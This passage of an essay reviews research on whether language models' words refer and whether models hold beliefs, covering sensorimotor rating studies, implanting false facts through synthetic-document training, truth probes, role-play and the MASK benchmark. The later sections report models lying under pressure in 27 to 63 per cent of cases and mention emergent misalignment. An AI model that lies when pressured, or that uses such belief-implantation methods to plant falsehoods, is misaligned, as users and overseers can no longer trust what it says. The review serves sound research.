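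One study in their review used such patterns to match new words with new pictures. Suppose a learner knows which pictures go with "dog" and "car", and has to match "wolf" and "lorry" with pictures A and B. The invented numbers below show how similar each new word is to the two known words, and how similar each new picture is to the two known pictures.

| | Similarity to dog | Similarity to car |
|---|---|---|
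| Word "wolf" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Word "lorry" | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Picture A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Picture B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

"Wolf" fits picture B and "lorry" fits picture A. In the study, this method was right about 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Another team started with no known pairs of words and pictures. Ten words can be matched to ten kinds of picture in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best fit was sometimes completely correct. A faster method sorted a standard set of photographs into ten categories with 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

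*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal to make progress on grounding by matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. The main difficulty for any such proposal is that one structure can match many things, as the coconut and the anchor illustrated. For example, the names of four towns at the corners of a square can be arranged on a map in eight ways that all keep the distances between the towns correct. Semantic spaces are less symmetrical, which is why the matching works as well as it does. But the text model's vectors probably match the vision model's vectors better than they match any animals, yet nobody thinks that the word "wolf" refers to a list of numbers in a vision model.

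A defender of the structural account must explain why the match with wolves matters more. The most plausible reason is that wolves helped to produce the pattern. People met wolves, photographed them and wrote about them, and both networks learned from the photographs and text. That is the causal connection in Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition, so the structural account needs it too.

Matching patterns are better at extending reference than at starting it. The learner in the first study could work out "wolf" because she already had "dog" and "car", much as someone with a small grounding set can learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. Similarly, a model whose states for a few hundred things had the right history might acquire states about many other things through their relations to the first few hundred. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for representations that get some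 of their content from more basic ones, so the two accounts can be combined.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the view, held by some, that agreement between networks is a sign that the networks are converging on a fundamental structure of reality. The shared pattern might instead come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, since people made or recorded all the data. For instance, a text model and a vision model might both put cats closer to dogs than to lynxes because people keep cats and dogs in the same houses, and write about and photograph them together.

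## Comparing models' sensory and bodily knowledge with people's

A language model has never smelled coffee or kicked a ball, but it has learned from text by people who have. Researchers test how much it has learned about such experiences by giving it questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The answers can show whether the model's knowledge resembles people's, which is a different question from whether its words refer to coffee and balls.

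### Eleven numbers for a word

Psychologists ask many people to rate words and publish the average ratings, which they call norms. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) contains ratings of 39,707 English words and phrases by 3,500 people. Raters scored, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly), how much they experienced each one by seeing, hearing, touching, smelling, tasting and feeling sensations inside the body. In a separate task, people rated how much they experienced each one through actions of the mouth, the rest of the head, the hand or arm, the foot or leg, and the torso.

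Each word therefore has eleven average ratings. "Echo" is rated high for hearing only, "liquid" is rated high for several senses, and "account" is rated low for all of them. Among the actions, "listen" is rated high for one part of the body and "driving" for several. The norms are based on 12.3 million individual ratings, and the raters were highly consistent, according to *Sensorimotor distance*, a later study that used the norms.

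Researchers can put the same questions to a model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate words ten times for each sense. These are its average ratings for "teatime":

| Taste | Smell | Sight | Touch | Inside the body | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

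Researchers then calculate the correlation between the model's ratings and people's across many words. Suppose people rate "echo", "teatime" and "justice" at 5, 2 and 0 for hearing, and a model rates them at 4, 3 and 1. The numbers differ, but the order is the same, so a correlation based on order is 1. A high correlation means that the model's ratings match people's on which words have more to do with hearing, even if the numbers themselves differ.

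### Better on feelings than on movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used 4,442 words from the Lancaster norms. They also used the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people rated words on other qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models are now old, and the OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023.

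When the researchers asked a model how much "you" experience a word through a sense or an action, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. Doing well on this question shows some knowledge of people's experience, but the model's answers are not reports of any experience of its own.

Because people also disagree with one another about these ratings, Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. For each model, the table shows the number of qualities for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

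| Model | Non-sensory qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a word's meaning is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm.

The team also compared how the ratings group words. "Pasta" and "roses" may both be rated high for smell, but across all six senses "pasta" is closer to "noodles". The OpenAI models' groupings resembled people's slightly less for the senses than for the non-sensory qualities, and much less for actions. The Google models did much worse on both senses and actions than on the non-sensory qualities, with no clear difference between senses and actions. The drop from senses to actions is therefore less general than the drop from non-sensory qualities to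 senses.

Xu and colleagues suggest that actions may be hard for language models because people seldom describe them in writing, or because knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models lacked a body and could learn about movement only from what people had recorded.

Newer models do much better on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities. On the five sensory qualities, ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.88. These scores are high, but they are not directly comparable with Xu's because the words and questions differed.

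Movement is less clear because the questionnaire had only one item about it, on self-motion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39 on this item, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12 and GPT-5.4 0.43. Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model, scored 0.69, but only 0.33 on the senses. Gemma is unlikely to have far more knowledge of movement than the larger models. The larger models may have interpreted the item differently from the human raters, so their low scores on this single item are weak evidence that models still have little knowledge of bodies.

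### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also used a task that, unlike a rating question, doesn't tell people which quality to think about. A person asked about "art" might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. The team asked each of the 21 models to give four such properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated this ten times.

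Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. If 30 per cent of people's answers for "art" concern internal states, compared with 10 per cent for "theory", a model resembles people in this respect if its share is also higher for "art". For each category, the team calculated the correlation between the model's shares and people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

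The table compares some of these scores with the same models' scores on the rating task.

| | Listing properties | Rating words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

The human ceiling is the correlation the team would expect between two separate groups of people. For ratings, the main text gives 0.89 and an appendix gives 0.78. The lower figure looks more plausible, because the appendix puts the ceilings for individual qualities between 0.62 and 0.91. If the ceiling is 0.78, the best models' ratings match people's about as closely as another group's would. On the listing task, every model scores far below the ceiling, and larger models do no better than smaller ones.

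The three leading models the team examined most closely gave many more verbal associations than people and mentioned internal states much less often. They gave about as many sensory and motor answers as people, but often for different words. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when answering freely. A model can correctly rate how closely "justice" is related to emotion, yet not name any emotion when asked what "justice" brings to mind. A person asked to list properties of justice may remember being treated unfairly and mention anger. A model has learned which words are likely to follow others, which could make "law" and "court" more likely answers than "anger".

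The team found some support for this inside two Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. For most of the qualities, the activity of at least one feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Strengthening the feature for internal states increased the share of answers about them by 9.4 percentage points, and strengthening the one for social matters increased the share of social answers by 14.7 points. These features therefore affect the answers, although some also respond to unrelated words.

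Differences in language and in how answers were collected may affect the size of the gap. The human answers to the 293 nouns came from a German study, while the models answered in English. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result, so translation is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The ceiling of 0.97 comes from comparing whole groups of people. One person giving four answers per noun would score well below that, and ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. But running a small model 100 times instead of ten raised its expected score only from 0.309 to 0.322, so a shortage of answers is not the main cause of the gap.

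Chlapanis and colleagues also say the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but their second experiment doesn't really support this. The models scored between 0.29 and 0.53 on its concrete words, which is better than on the abstract ones but still far below a human ceiling of more than 0.9.

Their "grounding gap" is a difference between people and models in the experiences and associations a word brings up. This is closest to sensorimotor grounding. The gap doesn't imply that the models' words fail to refer, since a lawyer who thinks only of statutes when she says "justice" is still talking about justice.

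### Training a model on people's ratings

If a model's ratings differ from people's, one remedy is to fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task) using people's ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*

The researchers trained one version of the model on English ratings of 2,358 words for all eleven senses and actions, a total of 25,938 examples. They trained a second on Dutch ratings of the corresponding words, for the six senses only. They then tested the models on 1,572 other words. The table shows how closely each version's grouping of the words matched people's, using all eleven ratings in English and the six sense ratings in Dutch.

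| Fine-tuning | English test words | Dutch test words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The test words were new, and training in one language also helped in the other, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers. The improvement also spread from the senses to actions: after training on Dutch ratings of the senses, the model's score for English words on actions alone rose from 0.105 to 0.345. For example, the model gave "shouter" fairly similar ratings for everything before fine-tuning, but after training on English ratings, it gave the word high ratings for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do.

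A third version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. Its ratings barely improved, and for five of the eleven senses and actions they were no better than the original model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't transfer well between different kinds of task, but their evidence covers only transfer from questions to ratings. Testing whether the models trained on ratings got better at answering the questions would be more revealing, because it would show whether they could use what they had learned for something other than giving ratings.

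The researchers describe the result as a reorganization of the model's representations. They point out that the words it rated most accurately before fine-tuning were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards, so it hadn't just improved by the same amount on every word. But they compared only the models' output ratings, not their internal activations. The same results could arise if the model already had most of the relevant information and learned to express it on the raters' scale.

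Other evidence makes this plausible. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict a word's eleven Lancaster ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from its word vector. The vectors came from older systems, including Word2Vec, which learns only from the words that occur near each other. On new words, the network's average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. Patterns of word use therefore contain a fair amount of information about the senses and the body, which a model could have learned before it was fine-tuned.

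Fine-tuning certainly reduced the gap between the model's ratings and people's, but it is less clear whether it reduced a gap in grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it could give some of the model's states the function of tracking how people experience things, because the training rewards getting this right and the average ratings are good evidence of it. Those states would then be about people's experience of shouters, which is different from hearing a shouter. The improvement also doesn't show that the model's word "shouter" referred to nothing before fine-tuning. If the model has learned more than how to fill in a questionnaire, it should also do better on questions that weren't used in training, such as whether you could hear a shouter through a wall.

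### What pictures add

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, with the text-only GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most on qualities that are closely related to sight in people's ratings. The strength of that relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across the 18 qualities, and for 26 per cent in a similar comparison between Gemini and PaLM 2. Images may have helped, and the benefit may have spread from sight to touch, since people often see the things they touch. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and their developers have not published enough about the training for anyone to isolate the effect of the images.

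Lee and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by testing two models they judged to be roughly similar in size, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 3,611 words. GPT-4o can also process sound and video, but its ratings were no better grounded than GPT-4's by the study's measures. The researchers also warn that a model could match people's ratings through its knowledge of language alone. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's before fine-tuning, even though the model can process images. Evidently, a model that can process images won't necessarily use what it learns from them when it answers questions about words.

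Researchers have also adapted psychologists' tests of the kind of simulation Barsalou described. An egg in a frying pan usually has a different shape from an egg in a carton, but a sentence about either may not mention shape. A model that compares pictures with text, if it is sensitive to the implied shape, should match the sentence about the frying pan more closely to a picture of a fried egg than to a picture of a whole one.

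*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* reports four preregistered studies of this kind. The models were sensitive to the colours and shapes that sentences implied, but not to size, orientation or loudness. Even for colour and shape, they could not fully account for people's responses. For shape, ViLT, which processes words and pictures together, predicted people's responses better than CLIP, which processes them separately and then compares the results. CLIP was trained on far more data, so how a model combines pictures with words may matter more than how many pictures it was trained on.

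These tests show that a model can connect a sentence with details that the sentence leaves out, but not that it simulates an experience, because it could pass them by learning to associate frying pans with flat eggs. People might also rely on such associations, but psychologists can look for effects on a person's own perception and movement, which a model that only matches pictures doesn't have.

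### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink" and outputs movements for a robot. One example is π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence's π-series. Its developers trained it on data that included recordings from several kinds of robot, as well as pictures and text from the web. They reported that it could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. *HWAM* (2026), a paper about humanoid robots, describes π0.5's successor, π0.7, as able to combine skills in new ways and transfer them between robots with different bodies.

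To clean a kitchen it has not seen before, a model must keep track of unfamiliar objects, and its mistakes can have physical consequences, such as breaking a plate, that mistakes on a questionnaire can't. But success at cleaning is weaker evidence about the model's words. If a sponge is the only thing beside the sink, a robot told to pick up the sponge can succeed even if it ignores the word "sponge". A stricter test would put several objects within reach and change only the instruction.

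*Robust skills, brittle grounding*, a 2026 study cited in *APT* (2026), used tasks that involve picking objects from among several to diagnose limits on how well such models generalize. Its title suggests that a robot can be good at picking things up but unreliable at connecting words with the right things. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, includes tests built for a similar reason, such as LIBERO-PRO, which is meant to measure more than memorization.

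Researchers could test directly what a body adds by giving the same model the Lancaster questions before and after training it on robot actions. If its ratings for the hand and arm improved much more than its ratings for smell, the training on actions would be the likely cause. Comparisons between different companies' models can't isolate the effect of that training.

### Grounding without a body

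Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system can be grounded without a body. By embodiment they mean having a place in the physical world. By grounding they mean whatever gives symbols consistent meanings by connecting them with things outside the symbols. Their main claim is about intelligence, which they define as having four abilities, and they argue that a digital system could have each:

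- *Motivation* requires a system to treat some situations as better than others. Feedback from its surroundings can establish this, and the surroundings needn't be physical.
- *Prediction* doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistical patterns.
- *Understanding causes* requires a system to act and see what changes. A program can do this with files and websites.
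- *Learning from experience* requires feedback and a way to improve. Programs have learned to play chess and Go extremely well by trial and error.

In one thought experiment, a language model runs on a server, remembers things by saving files, and can use the internet. A person gives it the goal of earning some money by a certain date. The model offers to fix people's code, sells small programs, checks which work pays best, and does more of that work. When a website requires proof that a human is present, the person helps, but only by following the model's instructions.

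Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that a computer is itself a physical object, and reply that what a program computes doesn't depend on the machine's physical form. They accept that embodiment may be necessary for physical intuition, but deny that intelligence requires it. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital world as rich and consistent as the physical one.

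The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks that physical intuition is part of intelligence will reject it. The person in the example is also a problem. She deals with the parts of the world that the model can't reach, so an enactivist could say that the model relies on her body.

The example works better for some words than for others. The model could learn from its own successes and failures what counts as a "file", a "refund" or a "late payment", none of which anyone can pick up. "Mug" is harder because it refers to a physical object. If the model sold mugs online, returned orders would teach it that customers reject cracked ones, so real mugs would shape its states for mugs through other people's actions. It would still not know what a warm mug feels like. This supports the view that reference doesn't require a body, while leaving room for Barsalou's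 claim that bodily experience adds something to understanding.

### What agreement with people can show

A model could give the same ratings as people without its words referring to anything. The Lancaster norms have been freely available online since 2019, and a program that looked up each word in the table would match them perfectly. Gupta and colleagues found that people and a network can agree even about invented words, which don't refer to anything. They asked 281 students which invented words seemed most related to each sense or action, and compared the students' choices with the network's predictions. For hearing, the two correlated at 0.69. The network gave "crilollering" the highest possible rating for hearing, perhaps because it looks like "hollering".

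Words can also refer without this kind of agreement. Someone who has never had a sense of smell might rate "coffee" at 0 for smell, but she still refers to coffee when she orders a cup. People born blind can talk about red strawberries. The Talking Heads robots could pick out the same rectangle even though their cameras measured it differently. If reference required closely matching experiences, people would often fail to talk about the same things.

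If a model's ratings agree with people's, that is useful evidence that the model's states carry information about how people experience the world, which is relevant to Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition for grounding. Disagreement can show which parts of that experience the model hasn't learned about, or has learned about but doesn't use. The second condition depends on why training favoured the model's states, which can't be determined from the ratings. Two models might give "coffee" the same eleven ratings even though training favoured the relevant states in one because they helped to predict the text of menus, and in the other because they helped a robot to fetch the right jar.

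## Implanted facts and what a model says it believes

Even if a language model's word "Paris" refers to the city, its sentence "I believe that Paris is in France" is true only if the model has that belief. To study whether models have beliefs, researchers have started deliberately training them on text that makes false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. A model trained this way might just repeat the claim, or it might also rely on it when it writes a recipe, estimates a bakery's costs or answers someone who disagrees. Whether any of this amounts to believing depends on what a belief is.

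### What would make it a belief?

Suppose Maria believes that the corner shop closes at six. On a *representational* account, some state inside her has this content and combines with her other states, such as her wish for milk, to make her leave the house by half past five. On a *dispositional* account, her belief is a matter of how she would act and react in various circumstances. For instance, she would tell a neighbour to hurry, and she would be surprised to find the shop open at seven. On an *interpretive* account, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she has the belief if we can predict her behaviour well by treating her as a rational agent who has it.

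These accounts nearly always agree about people but may disagree about a language model. A model could behave as if a claim were true without having a single state that represents it as true, or it could have such a state and not act on it consistently.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model believes nothing in the full sense, because it only models which words are likely to follow others, and its only contact with the world is through text. He accepts that it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is speaking figuratively. He thinks belief requires the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, and that a system that only predicts words can't exercise this ability as people do.

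Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses the task of predicting text with how a model does it. Keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, as storing latitudes can, so whether it has beliefs is mostly an empirical question.

Levinstein later defended models at greater length in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, written with Simon Goldstein. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by each of the main theories of representation. On their account, models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection. They also argue that a lack of senses does not rule out representation. But they stop short of saying that models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of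 belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive on this point but not decisive. They therefore answer Shanahan's doubt about representation but leave open his doubt about what a model does with its representations.

### Answering by thinking about the world

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" answers by thinking about armies and governments, not by searching her mind for a belief about war. She considers whether there will be a war, then puts "I think" in front of the answer. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of belief, because the question about her mind seems to lead straight through to a question about the world.

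A language model could do the same. Asked whether it believes that Rome is north of New York, it could work out which city is further north and add "I believe" to the result. Levinstein and Herrmann think that a model asked about its beliefs probably won't introspect, and they count this as one reason to distrust its reports. Transparency weakens this objection. If the model settles the geography question using the same internal state that guides its other answers about Rome, its report is true, and not by accident, even though it hasn't introspected.

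This only works for reports about what is so. GPT-4 could not have found out whether it had ever seen an instruction manual by thinking about instruction manuals. It also doesn't work if the judgement a speaker makes when asked differs from the one that guides her conduct, as when someone sincerely says that flying is safe but can't board the plane. To rule this out for a model, we have to find out whether it also acts on the claim it states when nobody is asking about its beliefs.

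### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts, including one about cakes, which people usually bake at about 350°F. Developers might want to implant such facts to control what a model takes to be true during a safety test. For each one the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it held, and then tried three ways of getting it into Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta:

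- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible. The team used whichever worked best.
- *Editing.* A program called AlphaEdit changed selected parameters directly, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to 450°F.
- *Training on synthetic documents.* A model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted. The team trained Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to stop it from bringing up the fact all the time.

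They then tested what they call *generality*, or whether the model used the fact when it was relevant but nobody had mentioned it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well. Editing did badly because it often changed one consequence of the fact and left the others unchanged.

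The two methods that had done well, prompting and training on documents, differed in tests of *robustness*. The team told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. How well the training worked also depended on how plausible the fact was.

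| Kind of false fact | Example | Did it usually survive challenge after document training? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
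| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not reliably |

The gravity case is hard to describe in terms of belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when it had to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Transparency doesn't help here, because the model reaches different answers in different settings when it considers whether the law is true. A dispositional account can allow that the model half-believes the law, as some people half-believe in luck.

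The team also had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, which made almost no difference to whether it stood by the implanted claims. This is weaker evidence of settled belief than it would be in a person, because the model rarely reversed its first conclusion, whether true or false. The team suspects that training for reasoning doesn't encourage models to criticize their existing views.

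### Truth probes

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model that acts on a claim also represents it as true. Researchers have tried to find out with truth probes. They run true and false sentences through a model, record its activations at the end of each sentence, and train a classifier, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones. They hope the probe will then show what the model takes to be true, whatever it writes.

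In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes of this kind did well on topics they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for another Meta model, LLaMA 30B, and tried them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of science sentences that probes on three late layers classified correctly.

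| Layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after training that included other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

The last column is the most damaging, because the probes' training had also included the original versions of the sentences they got wrong. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but stops doing so when "not" is added.

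Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. Their probe gives a sentence and its negation the scores p₊ and p₋, and training reduces

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]².

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second penalises scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. But a probe can also reach the lower loss by giving 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this pattern on the last layer, where the average score was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and the probe was right about 55 per cent of the time.

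Better training data might fix these particular failures. Their other objections would remain:

- People can label only sentences whose truth they already know, and on those sentences "true" may coincide with "true and commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks". Checking for consistency doesn't separate them either, since the probability that a claim is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also adds up to 1.
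- Like a latitude probe, a truth probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast well by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't what he believes.

Slocum and colleagues used newer probes, which they checked on other sets of simple statements. After document training, these probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most obviously false claims. Prompting had much the same effect, although prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. So the probes didn't distinguish claims that a model would maintain when challenged from claims that it would drop.

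The team then tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted with 20 true facts and 20 false ones. They searched for any single direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones on topics absent from the probe's training data. The probe flagged most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A flag doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the statement, because the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

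Escaping detection doesn't prove belief either. Thousands of documents that treat 450°F as the normal temperature also make that claim look widely accepted, so a probe for "widely asserted" would respond in the same way as a probe for truth. The probe results support the behavioural ones but would be weak evidence alone.

### Playing Darwin

A model can also assert things because it is playing someone who would. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin and Aristotle, and five typical people of past eras. The researchers compared false statements the person would have accepted, such as that a luminous ether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

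When given a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about the character's name, birthplace and era in character every time, but the model's truth-probe scores barely changed. The team also tried three kinds of training. In the table, a probe score of 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test whether the model would defend a claim, the team attributed the claim to the model and then objected that many experts disagreed.

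| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training starts from a short description of the person's outlook. It rewards answers that fit the description over the model's usual ones, then adds passages in which the character reflects on himself. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated topics. The emergent misalignment row uses different statements, and its probe figure comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

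Even so, the table shows that behaviour and representation do not always change together. Character training made the model defend its claims at least as often as the misaligned model did, but changed the probe score less than half as much. On a dispositional account, both models would have something like belief. Someone who trusts the probes would say that the model playing Darwin has mostly learned to argue like him. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand and accept that their probes might measure how likely a statement is to appear.

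Training a model to speak in character can also affect reports that have nothing to do with the character. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with one of six beliefs about themselves. Each model then answered a questionnaire for which clinicians had written six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the 16.7 per cent measured before training. Models trained to react as someone incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly, three to six times as often as models trained to react as someone capable. So if training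 has given a model a diffident character, its "I don't know" is poor evidence that it lacks a belief.

### A false fact in the prompt

Implanting facts by training on synthetic documents takes a separate run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one model that would accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, in the tags. They then tested the model on facts left out of the training documents.

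A response counted as a success if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the tags as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The original model scored low because it nearly always mentioned where the facts came from, even though it often went along with them.

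The new model abandoned the fact more easily than one trained on documents about a single fact, especially when a user pushed back. To strengthen the effect, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tags. This raised the success rate but, as they point out, also made it harder to trust. The model could learn to stop mentioning the tags whether or not it came to believe the fact.

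They therefore looked for a sign that the reward had not targeted. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's intermediate activations make it more likely to produce, and counted how often these were words like "false" and "wrong". Such words came up often when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly at all when the trained model did. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false, though it could be answering as if the fact were true without marking it as either true or false.

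### What a model says under pressure

Transparency also fails if something gives the speaker a reason to say what she doesn't think. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured how often this happens with models, using 1,500 examples. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking for publicity material for a client who would be embarrassed by the truth. In separate conversations, the team asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.

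If a model's neutral answers agree, the team takes them as its belief. A statement made under pressure is a lie if it contradicts that belief. A model that has its facts wrong can therefore still be honest. If a model avoids the question, or its neutral answers conflict, the result doesn't count as a lie.

The leading models of early 2025 lied in 27 per cent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 per cent (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 45 per cent. Newer models may behave differently. The headline honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie, so it counts evasions as honest and makes models look more honest than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73 per cent on this measure, although no model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

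Calling these answers lies assumes that the model believes B, but B is only another statement. Ren and colleagues rely on B being stable and on the neutral prompt not pushing the model towards a different answer, which is a reasonable way to apply transparency. The role-play results give this some support, since a prompt changed what a model asserted but barely changed its truth-probe scores. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of character, about its earlier statements, and its answers matched their labels 84 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o could have produced those answers by comparing its earlier statements with the facts, so the match doesn't show that it remembered intending to deceive anyone.

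### From stated confidence to decisions

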